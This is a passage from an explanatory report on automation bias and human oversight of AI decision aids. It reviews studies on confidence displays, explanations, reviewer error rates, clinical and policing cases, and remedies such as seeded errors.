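Selective feedback could be worse than none. If a caseworker hears about outcomes only through complaints, g is 0 every time she learns anything. According to the model, her baseline trust will then keep falling even if the system is right in 98 files out of 100, so she would learn to ignore good advice.

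An agency could supply the missing feedback by having staff judge past cases and telling them the actual outcome straight after each one. The trivia players, who heard the answers as they played, cut their share of wrong bonus answers from 28 to 18 per cent over the rounds. But where a developer can recalibrate an overconfident score for everybody, it makes little sense to leave each member of staff to learn to correct for it by trial and error.

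### Numbers adjusted for human perception

Good calibration may still not be enough, because people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Psychologists call this probability weighting, and it forms part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In the version that Nizri and colleagues used, a stated probability p has the effect of

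w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.71, an estimate from a survey of Americans. A forecast of 90 per cent then feels like 79, and one of 10 per cent feels like 17. Nizri and colleagues ran the formula backwards. To make a true 80 per cent feel like 80, the display has to show about 91.

Two experiments tested the correction with online workers in the United States. In one, 150 people planning outdoor activities saw the chance of rain and said how likely they were to cancel. In the other, 175 people playing loan officers said how likely they were to approve an application, before and after seeing the chance of repayment. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Different groups saw raw scores, calibrated scores, raw or calibrated scores with the perception correction, or corrected scores with random outcomes.

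Calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. Calibrated scores with the correction produced a significantly higher correlation between decisions and predictions than every alternative, except corrected raw scores in the loan task. Trust ratings did not differ significantly among the four displays with real outcomes.

Nizri and colleagues measured whether decisions followed the predictions, but did not show that the decisions were better. An agency that wants fewer wrong decisions would have to measure those directly. A display with more extreme numbers can also raise a correlation just by spreading the predictions out. That can't be the whole explanation, since the group with random outcomes saw equally extreme numbers and had a lower correlation.

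### Is it honest to show an adjusted number?

Defenders of the correction can argue that the purpose of showing a number is to give people an accurate belief. If people who see "80 per cent" act as if the chance were 70, an adjusted number would inform them better than the accurate one. Nizri and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues that went further by deliberately overstating an AI's confidence. People who saw the inflated confidence made more accurate final decisions.

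However, people also use the displayed number for other purposes. A lawyer who finds "91 per cent" in a file will reasonably take it to mean that the system is right 91 times in 100, when the true figure is 80. The correction is based on a population average, so it misleads a colleague who takes probabilities at face value. Anyone who learns from experience, as Li and Steyvers's participants did, will discover that the scores are too high and mark them down, which undoes the correction. Probability weighting may not be a mistake, either. Someone who hesitates at 90 per cent may care a great deal about the other 10, and a display that pushes her past her hesitation leads her to act against that concern.

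Inflating the displayed confidence is also risky. It helps only when people follow the system too little, and it would add to the errors of people who already follow it too much. The case for undisclosed adjustment in a sensitive setting therefore looks weak. A developer can leave the number alone and change the form of the message, for example by writing "right in 8 of 10 similar cases", as Zhang and colleagues did, or by stating what the agency's rules require at that score. If an agency does use adjusted numbers, it should say so on the screen and keep the true ones in the file. It is not known whether the adjustment would still work once people knew about it.

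### When explanations help

An explanation can make any answer more persuasive, whether right or wrong, by acting as a general sign of competence. Many designers hope that explanations will also help people judge the advice on its merits, using the quality of the reasons to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

Among the earlier experiments that Schemmer and colleagues collected, explanations that showed which features of a case had influenced the AI improved reliance in two studies, made no difference in one and made it worse in two (Bansal and colleagues, 2021; Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). Bansal and colleagues did find an improvement when they adapted the explanation to the AI's confidence.

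Some explanations raise one of the two reliance rates but lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples adopted more of the right advice than people who saw only the influential features, but they resisted less of the wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. There was no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

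When an AI is much more accurate than its users, explanations that simply persuade people to agree with it can appear to improve their judgement. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Lai and Tan in which the AI detected deception with 87 per cent accuracy and people with 51 per cent. Explanations raised people's accuracy but also made them more willing to accept the AI's wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit in their own test of explanations, though with only nine participants they could easily have missed one.

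Cohen and colleagues offer the best evidence that the task matters. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation, even though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

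Two further experiments compared displays, with 20 people in each group and an AI that answered six in ten questions correctly. One used more of the visual puzzles, and the other used verbal logic questions from the law-school test.

| Task and display | Agreed with right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles, language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
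| Verbal logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Verbal logic, explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Verbal logic, language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The differences between displays on the visual puzzles could be due to chance. On the verbal questions, people given a language model's explanation did significantly better than every other group and beat the AI's own score of 60 per cent. They accepted more of its right answers and caught more of its wrong ones, which happened in few of these experiments.

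A likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question, but can't easily test a description of a visual pattern without solving the puzzle. If so, explanations should help a caseworker most when they point to something in the file. In the trivia matches, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often, which fits this idea. But the groups were small and different models produced the explanations for the verbal and visual tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even the best group on the verbal questions left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

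Checking an explanation against the file also has a limit. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A caseworker who confirms the stated reason has learned something about the claim but may still not know how the system assessed it.

### Long answers and cautious wording

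The wording of a language model's answer also signals confidence, intentionally or not. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

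When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to the truth, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A public body could make this change cheaply, but the wording would be only as reliable as the model's internal confidence.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that people accepted most of an AI's mistakes when the signal was poor. A person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place but could not see the result. Another 210 people then saw recordings of such exchanges and judged whether the AI had picked the intended piece. With the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78 per cent of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all.

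The researchers then added a precise description of each chosen piece, and an expression of doubt for moves they knew were wrong. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36 per cent, while people still accepted 74 per cent of the right ones. But no real system can identify its wrong moves this reliably. When the researchers instead based the expressions of doubt on the AI's own uncertainty, which predicted errors barely better than chance, people became more cautious but did not make better decisions.

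A poor uncertainty signal can lead people to reject more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose, for example, that 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it adds "I'm not sure" to 55 per cent of its wrong answers and 45 per cent of its right ones. It will hedge 11 wrong answers and 36 right ones, so a reader who rejects every hedged answer will reject more than three right answers for each wrong one. An agency should therefore measure how well a system's uncertainty separates right from wrong answers on its own cases before expressing that uncertainty in words. The models that Poelitz and colleagues tested seldom expressed any doubt, and the best of them asked for clarification on only about one instruction in six.

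### Asking people to think first

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer, or at least wait, before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs, which they called cognitive forcing, in a 2021 experiment. The designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than those who don't, so the designs may not help the staff who need them most.

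Koch describes a related field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Those who had used an ordinary AI tutor did 17 per cent worse than other students once it was taken away. A version that made students set out their reasoning before it revealed the answer avoided most of this loss. That result concerns learning rather than reliance, but a caseworker who still has the skill to decide alone is also better placed to notice a mistake.

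A drawback of thinking first is that people become attached to their first answer. In the visual puzzles, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds that a person would adopt conflicting advice by about 42 per cent. This resistance is harmful unless confident people are usually right. In the trivia matches, teams failed to adopt correct suggestions (3.9 per cent) more often than they gave up correct answers for wrong suggestions (1.7 per cent). When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the rate of failure to switch to a correct suggestion rose to 64.5 per cent.

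Requiring staff to give their own answer before they see the system's advice is most useful where over-reliance is the main danger and staff have real knowledge of the task. Where they know little about it and the system is much better than they are, the requirement will probably make them reject good advice. It also takes time, so an agency might reserve it for cases where a wrong decision would be hard to reverse.

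### Testing a display before using it

Most participants in these experiments were online workers who earned a few dollars for an unfamiliar task. The trivia players were experts, but they were playing a game. Professionals have more knowledge and more to lose, though wrong advice can mislead them too. The AI in the experiments was also wrong unusually often: in a quarter of cases for Zhang and colleagues, 40 per cent in Cohen and colleagues' comparisons of displays, and half for Schemmer and colleagues and for Li and Steyvers. People may be more alert when they see a mistake every few minutes than when they see one a week.

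An agency therefore needs to test a confidence display on its own staff and files, but ordinary work produces few cases in which the system is wrong and the officer's first answer is right. Suppose the system is right in 95 per cent of files, officers are right in 90 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only about 45 files in 1,000 will be such cases. If officers reject the wrong advice in 32 of them, the rate is 71 per cent, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so a pilot of that size could not detect a ten-point improvement.

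The agency can collect such cases faster by adding old files that it knows the system got wrong. If it adds too many, staff will become more suspicious than in normal work, and the pilot will overstate how well they resist wrong advice. Adding a few unmarked files a week over several months would be slower but give a more realistic estimate. Staff would also have to record their own answer first on the test files, which itself prompts them to think. After the pilot, the agency should either keep that step or expect staff to rely on the system somewhat more than they did during it.

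## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Organisations that have a person check every output usually expect that person to remove the system's mistakes. Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces by overturning correct outputs.

### Review as signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. For a reviewer, the signal is a wrong output. Her hit rate, h, is the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and her false-alarm rate, f, is the share of right outputs she overturns.

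Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. She corrects half of the errors, which leaves 100. She also overturns 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which creates 98 new errors. The total is now 198, only two fewer than before.

If e is the system's error rate, review reduces errors only if h × e is larger than f × (1 − e). This reviewer therefore reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 1.96 per cent of cases. The table shows what happens if her two rates stay the same while the system gets better or worse.

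| Wrong before review | Corrected | Right decisions overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 95 | 345 |
| 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The same reviewer removes almost a third of a poor system's errors but multiplies a very good system's errors by more than five.

She could of course become more reluctant to overturn. The theory separates her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, called d′, from the amount of suspicion she needs before she acts. If her suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of output, then

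d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Here d′ is 0 − (−2.33) = 2.33. With the same ability and a stricter threshold, she could correct 61 of the 200 errors and overturn only 22 right decisions, which would leave 161 errors. That is the best she can do. If only 20 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, even the best threshold would remove less than one error on average.

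People seem to need more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Requiring more evidence may reduce total errors, but it is dangerous where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in screening for tumours.

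An agency can make review more effective in two ways. It can review only the files with the lowest confidence scores. If the lowest-scoring 1,000 files contain 120 of the 200 errors, and the reviewer is as accurate on them as on the rest, this leaves about 149 errors for a tenth of the work. The agency can also give the reviewer access to information the system lacks. An officer who reviews every file and can telephone the employer might correct 80 per cent of the errors and overturn one right decision in 1,000, which leaves about 50 errors.

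### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on automation bias among professionals is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

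| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5 per cent of the wrong suggestions but rejected about 18 per cent of the right ones. If those rates hold for the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions, these radiologists got about 71 per cent of ratings correct, against 70 per cent for someone who accepted every suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists rejected right and wrong suggestions about equally often. Since most suggestions were right, their review made the ratings worse, leaving about 62 per cent correct.

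The size of the effect does not apply to clinics. As Sánchez points out, commercial systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and the radiologists' decisions did not affect patients. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the study compares right advice with wrong advice but does not measure how the same radiologists perform alone.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63.3 per cent of the scans unremarkable without the marks but only 23.3 per cent with them. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3. Each percentage is based on only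 30 readings, so the contrast with the mammography experiment, where even veterans followed wrong advice, may be partly due to chance. Deciding whether a marked blood vessel is an aneurysm may also be easier to do independently than choosing a category on a scale.

A reviewer also has to notice when the system has failed to flag a problem, and this may be harder. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also spent less time looking at these cases. They seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as evidence that there was nothing to find. The researchers included many AI errors in the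 test and had only ten readers, but the result fits the hint in the German screening study that a "normal" tag may make radiologists look less carefully.

Reviewers can also miss mistakes in advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that replaced the system with a senior colleague's opinion would therefore still have to worry about whether anyone checks that opinion.

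### Doctors and flawed language-model advice

Language models give written advice, with reasons, on problems that have no fixed list of answers. Early evidence suggested that doctors made too little use of this advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found no clear benefit from giving physicians access to GPT-4. The physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent.

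Researchers in Pakistan then tested what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

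The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six recommendations were flawed, so if scores on the other three cases were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases would be about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants did so.

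In the trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from the system's mistakes. We cannot conclude that training is useless, because, as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Errors are especially easy to pass on in some tasks, such as reviewing drafted messages. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors or dangerous omissions. Doctors sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the flawed drafts unedited, and Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Three-quarters of the doctors had called the drafts safe. A finished draft gives a doctor little reason to think the case through from the beginning, and someone who reads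 for tone and grammar is unlikely to notice a missing warning.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases, giving up to three diagnoses for each. One group worked alone. The other first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise. The right diagnosis was on the list in 37.2 per cent of cases without AI and 57.5 per cent with it.

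Only one of 69 answers that began right became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This is weak evidence against automation bias, because the 69 appear to be all the answers that began right, including those for which GPT-5 was right too. The relevant cases are those in which a doctor began right and GPT-5 was wrong, and there must be fewer of them. The doctors more often erred by not taking correct advice. In 178 cases they began wrong and GPT-5 was right, but they adopted the correction in only 85. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 per cent, so the advice that the doctors were too cautious to take was much more often good than bad.

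A reviewer who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen subset. The doctor's first diagnosis agreed with a wrong suggestion 55.8 per cent of the time when the suggestion was visible and 38.8 per cent of the time when it was hidden. The agreement with hidden suggestions was presumably because the case misled both the doctor and the assistant.

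The 17-point difference is therefore a better estimate of the harm than the 56 per cent, though with so few doctors it could be due to chance. Overall, one of the doctor's three diagnoses was right in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3 per cent without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because doctors without it could not look anything up. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

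Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The researchers take this as strong evidence against wholesale copying. The result rules out a large general effect on what doctors write, but it provides little evidence about the rare cases in which the chatbot was wrong, where automation bias would cause harm.

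An organisation also cannot count on doctors to discover a system's faults through experience. In Vinas, Blanco and Matute's *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI falsely classified fictitious patients as either highly or hardly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians treated the patients one at a time and saw results showing that both groups responded equally, but they struggled to learn that the classification was wrong. Li and Steyvers' participants corrected for an overconfident AI within 50 trials, but they learned after each trial whether it had been right. A treatment result is weaker evidence, because some patients recover whether or not the AI's classification is correct.

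### When two are worse than one

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. For each experiment, it compares people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone. The shortfall appeared in tasks where people made decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks where they created something, such as text.

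People and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Someone who knows birds can tell when to overrule the AI, but someone who is near chance on hotel reviews, like a reviewer with a low d′, can only overrule it at random.

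The comparison is demanding. Vaccaro and colleagues picked the better performer after seeing the results, which slightly favours the winner, and an agency does not always know beforehand which performer will be better. Leaving the system to work alone is also not always lawful or acceptable. When it isn't, the relevant question is whether people do better with the system than without it, and they usually do.

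Later clinical research has found similar results. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform either the AI alone or the better of the two. It also mentions algorithm aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested two collaborative designs meant to avoid these problems. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Bentegeac and colleagues report that the two designs reached 85 and 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for conventional resources and 90 per cent for the AI alone.

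Most of these studies use written cases in which somebody has already gathered the relevant facts. A doctor on a ward has to notice which facts matter, and she can see and question the patient, which gives her information the AI lacks. The experiments may therefore understate what she adds in practice.

### A risk rating that police can raise

Spain's Interior Ministry has used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system computes a risk level from "not appreciable" to "extreme", which determines what protection the woman gets. Officers may raise the level if they think the woman is in more danger, but they may not lower it, because an unnecessary patrol does much less harm than a missed threat.

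Officers rarely use this power. They kept the computed level in about 95 per cent of cases, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas had no access to the system's internal data and relied on public records and on interviews with lawyers and with women who had been through the process. It criticised the lack of independent scrutiny. Many of the women described difficulties with the questionnaire, which they answered at a police station shortly after an assault. An officer who knows only these answers has little basis for disagreeing with the result.

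The 95 per cent figure does not by itself prove automation bias. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 ratings are too low and officers raise 500. They would correct all 500 errors if they chose perfectly, but only about 25 if they chose at random. Officers change 5 per cent of the ratings in both cases, so an auditor needs to know what happened to the women afterwards to tell the two apart.

Satariano and Toll Pifarré (2024), in The New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her.*, cite a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk, and an officer could have raised the rating in each of those cases. But most women in the system had one of those two ratings, so many of the deaths would fall in those groups even if the score separated risks fairly well. Judging the officers would require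 comparing death and assault rates among women whose ratings they raised with the rates among similar women whose ratings they left unchanged. These figures describe the version before VioGén 2, which the ministry introduced in 2025.

### A face match and an arrest

Police use face recognition to compare an image of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs. The system gives each photograph a similarity score and lists the closest candidates. A high score means that the two images are similar by the system's measure. It is not the probability that the person committed the crime, which also depends on how many people are in the database and whether the culprit is among them.

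Suppose police search a million photographs with a threshold that an innocent person's photograph passes one time in 10,000. They should expect about 100 false matches. If the culprit has a 50 per cent chance of being in the database, and the system finds him 90 per cent of the time if he is there, they should expect 0.45 true matches. The chance that any one match is the culprit is then less than one in 200. Even if the false match rate were one in a million, the chance would be only about 31 per cent. Many police systems also return their closest candidates whether or not any passes a threshold, so a search produces names even when the culprit is not in the database.

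Human reviewers are supposed to catch the system's mistakes, but the system selects as candidates the people in the database who look most like the suspect. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists from a system for screening passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points.

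*Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Hill, The New York Times, 2020) describes how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's surveillance video through a face recognition system, which returned Williams's driving-licence photograph. The state police's report to Detroit stated prominently that the match was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.

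The Detroit police then ran what was meant to be an independent check. They showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She had seen the surveillance video but had not witnessed the theft, and she picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face to show that it was someone else, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

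The line-up added almost no evidence of guilt, because it tested resemblance a second time. Suppose the contractor would pick the culprit 90 per cent of the time and an innocent man whom the system had selected as a lookalike 80 per cent of the time. Her choice would then raise a 31 per cent chance of guilt to only about 34 per cent. A different kind of evidence, such as telephone records, could raise it much further. Suppose records would place the telephones of 90 per cent of culprits near the shop, but those of only 1 per cent of innocent lookalikes. A record placing the suspect's telephone there would raise the same 31 per cent chance to about 98 per cent. Such evidence can also clear a suspect. Williams, for example, had posted a video from his car on his way home from work at about the time of the theft.

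The human safeguards (the written warning, the analyst, the detective and the witness) failed together because each relied on the same resemblance. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one without other evidence linking the person to the crime.

### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

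*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee the algorithms.

Green's first objection is that the evidence contradicts this assumption. People often can't judge the quality of algorithmic advice, and they fail to override it when they should. His second objection, a political one, is that an agency that wants to use an unreliable or unjust system can answer its critics by promising that a person will make the final decision. The promise makes the system acceptable without improving it. When something goes wrong, the official who made the decision takes the blame for faults that the vendor and the agency's leaders built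 in.

He would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the form of oversight it proposes. The public could then review and reject the justification.

Reviewers do sometimes catch mistakes, even under poor conditions, which is one answer to Green. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-protection hotline in the United States where a technical fault had made the system show call workers wrong risk scores for some families. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information from the call and from case records, so they could notice that a score did not fit. Because the study observed professionals dealing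 with real errors in the field, it is the best reason not to assume that the laboratory evidence applies to all review. It doesn't refute Green, however, since he asks agencies for exactly this kind of evidence about their own arrangements.

Review also has purposes besides reducing errors. A woman who loses her benefit needs someone who can hear her side, give reasons and change the outcome. This matters even if the reviewer is no more accurate on average than the system, because the claimant brings facts that neither the reviewer nor the system had. Appeals are also better suited than routine review to catching errors, because people are more likely to appeal when a decision is wrong, so a larger share of the files that reach the reviewer contain errors.

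Written reasons can also serve accountability. Sánchez reports that the body that handles negligence claims for the English health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. He endorses a lawyer's advice that clinicians should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation beyond the fact that the system made it, and should record that reason. An agency could then look for patterns in how reviewers disagree with the system.

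But Robodebt shows the limits of this reply, since successful appeals there did not stop the averaging. Appeals protect only the people who make them, so protecting everyone else requires someone with the power to stop the system. That power is closer to the institutional control Green wants than to the review of individual cases. Legal duties of oversight can require that someone have it, but they cannot ensure that anyone uses it.

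### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. The overseer must understand the system and the consequences of intervening, have the power to intervene, control her own actions (which fatigue or threats can prevent), and have the right motives. The conditions are plausible, and at least one was unmet in several of the failures above. The VioGén officer lacked independent knowledge and could intervene in only one direction. However, tests of practical remedies are uneven.

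**An independent first look** was part of the Swedish screening trial, as Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) point out, but the trial didn't vary it, so nobody can say how much it contributed. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) did vary it in *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. A first look therefore seems to make people more independent without making them better at recognising errors. The kidney specialists, who rejected half of the good advice they got after a first look, may have needed less independence.

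**A second opinion from other AI models** has been tested in one randomised trial. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

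The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. It also probably shows the method at its best, because a person wrote the errors into ChatGPT's advice and the three other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. If the other models shared a mistake that ChatGPT had made itself, the light would be green despite the error.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) tested giving online workers more time on cases where the AI had low confidence. The extra time reduced the AI's influence on their answers and improved results where the AI was wrong. We don't know whether the same is true of a caseworker with ten years' experience, but she could hardly check evidence she has no time to open.

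**Accountability** also has some experimental support. In a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggests making users feel accountable for their own decisions. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) had tested this with students in a simulated cockpit. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. An organisation that punishes reviewers only for departing from the system's advice will get more of these errors, because accepting the output is then safer for their careers.

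No trial in this field has varied the reviewer's authority. The hotline study suggests that people will override a system even when they must ask permission, but it had no comparison group with full authority. Robodebt's history suggests that authority over single files is not enough, and an experiment on single files could not detect this.

**Seeded errors** are deliberate mistakes that a supervisor plants among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary luggage. Seeding gives reviewers feedback they would otherwise lack and exposes them to errors more often. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that, in laboratory image searches, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback made people more willing to report targets when targets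 became rare again. No comparable trial seems to exist for officials who review welfare or credit decisions.

Even without such a trial, an agency can use seeding to measure how often reviewers catch wrong decisions. If it plants 200 wrong decisions over a year and reviewers correct 100, their hit rate is 50 per cent, give or take about seven points. With 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 22 points. The agency must also recheck a sample of the decisions that reviewers overturned, because seeding reveals only the hit rate, and a reviewer who rejected every second file would also catch about half the planted errors. The planted cases should resemble the system's real mistakes, including cases it should have flagged but didn't, and someone has to remove them before a letter goes out.

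## How much oversight should each level of risk bring, and what does the law require?

A person who checks every output will still miss some of a system's mistakes and may add new ones, so an organisation has to choose oversight that suits each decision. The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, recommends formal, fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low. Canada and the EU both have rules based on this idea, but they measure risk differently.

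### Four ways to oversee a system

A person can approve every decision before it takes effect, which is often called having a human in the loop. The system can also act by itself while someone monitors it and can step in. Alternatively, staff can review only exceptions or a random sample, or the organisation can decide not to automate at all.

| Arrangement | Suits decisions that are | Main weakness |
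|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | Serious, hard to reverse and few in number | Becomes a formality when volume is high |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Fast and reversible, with errors that show quickly | Harm continues until someone notices |
| Review by exception or sample | Numerous and mostly routine | Misses errors that look normal or fall outside the sample |
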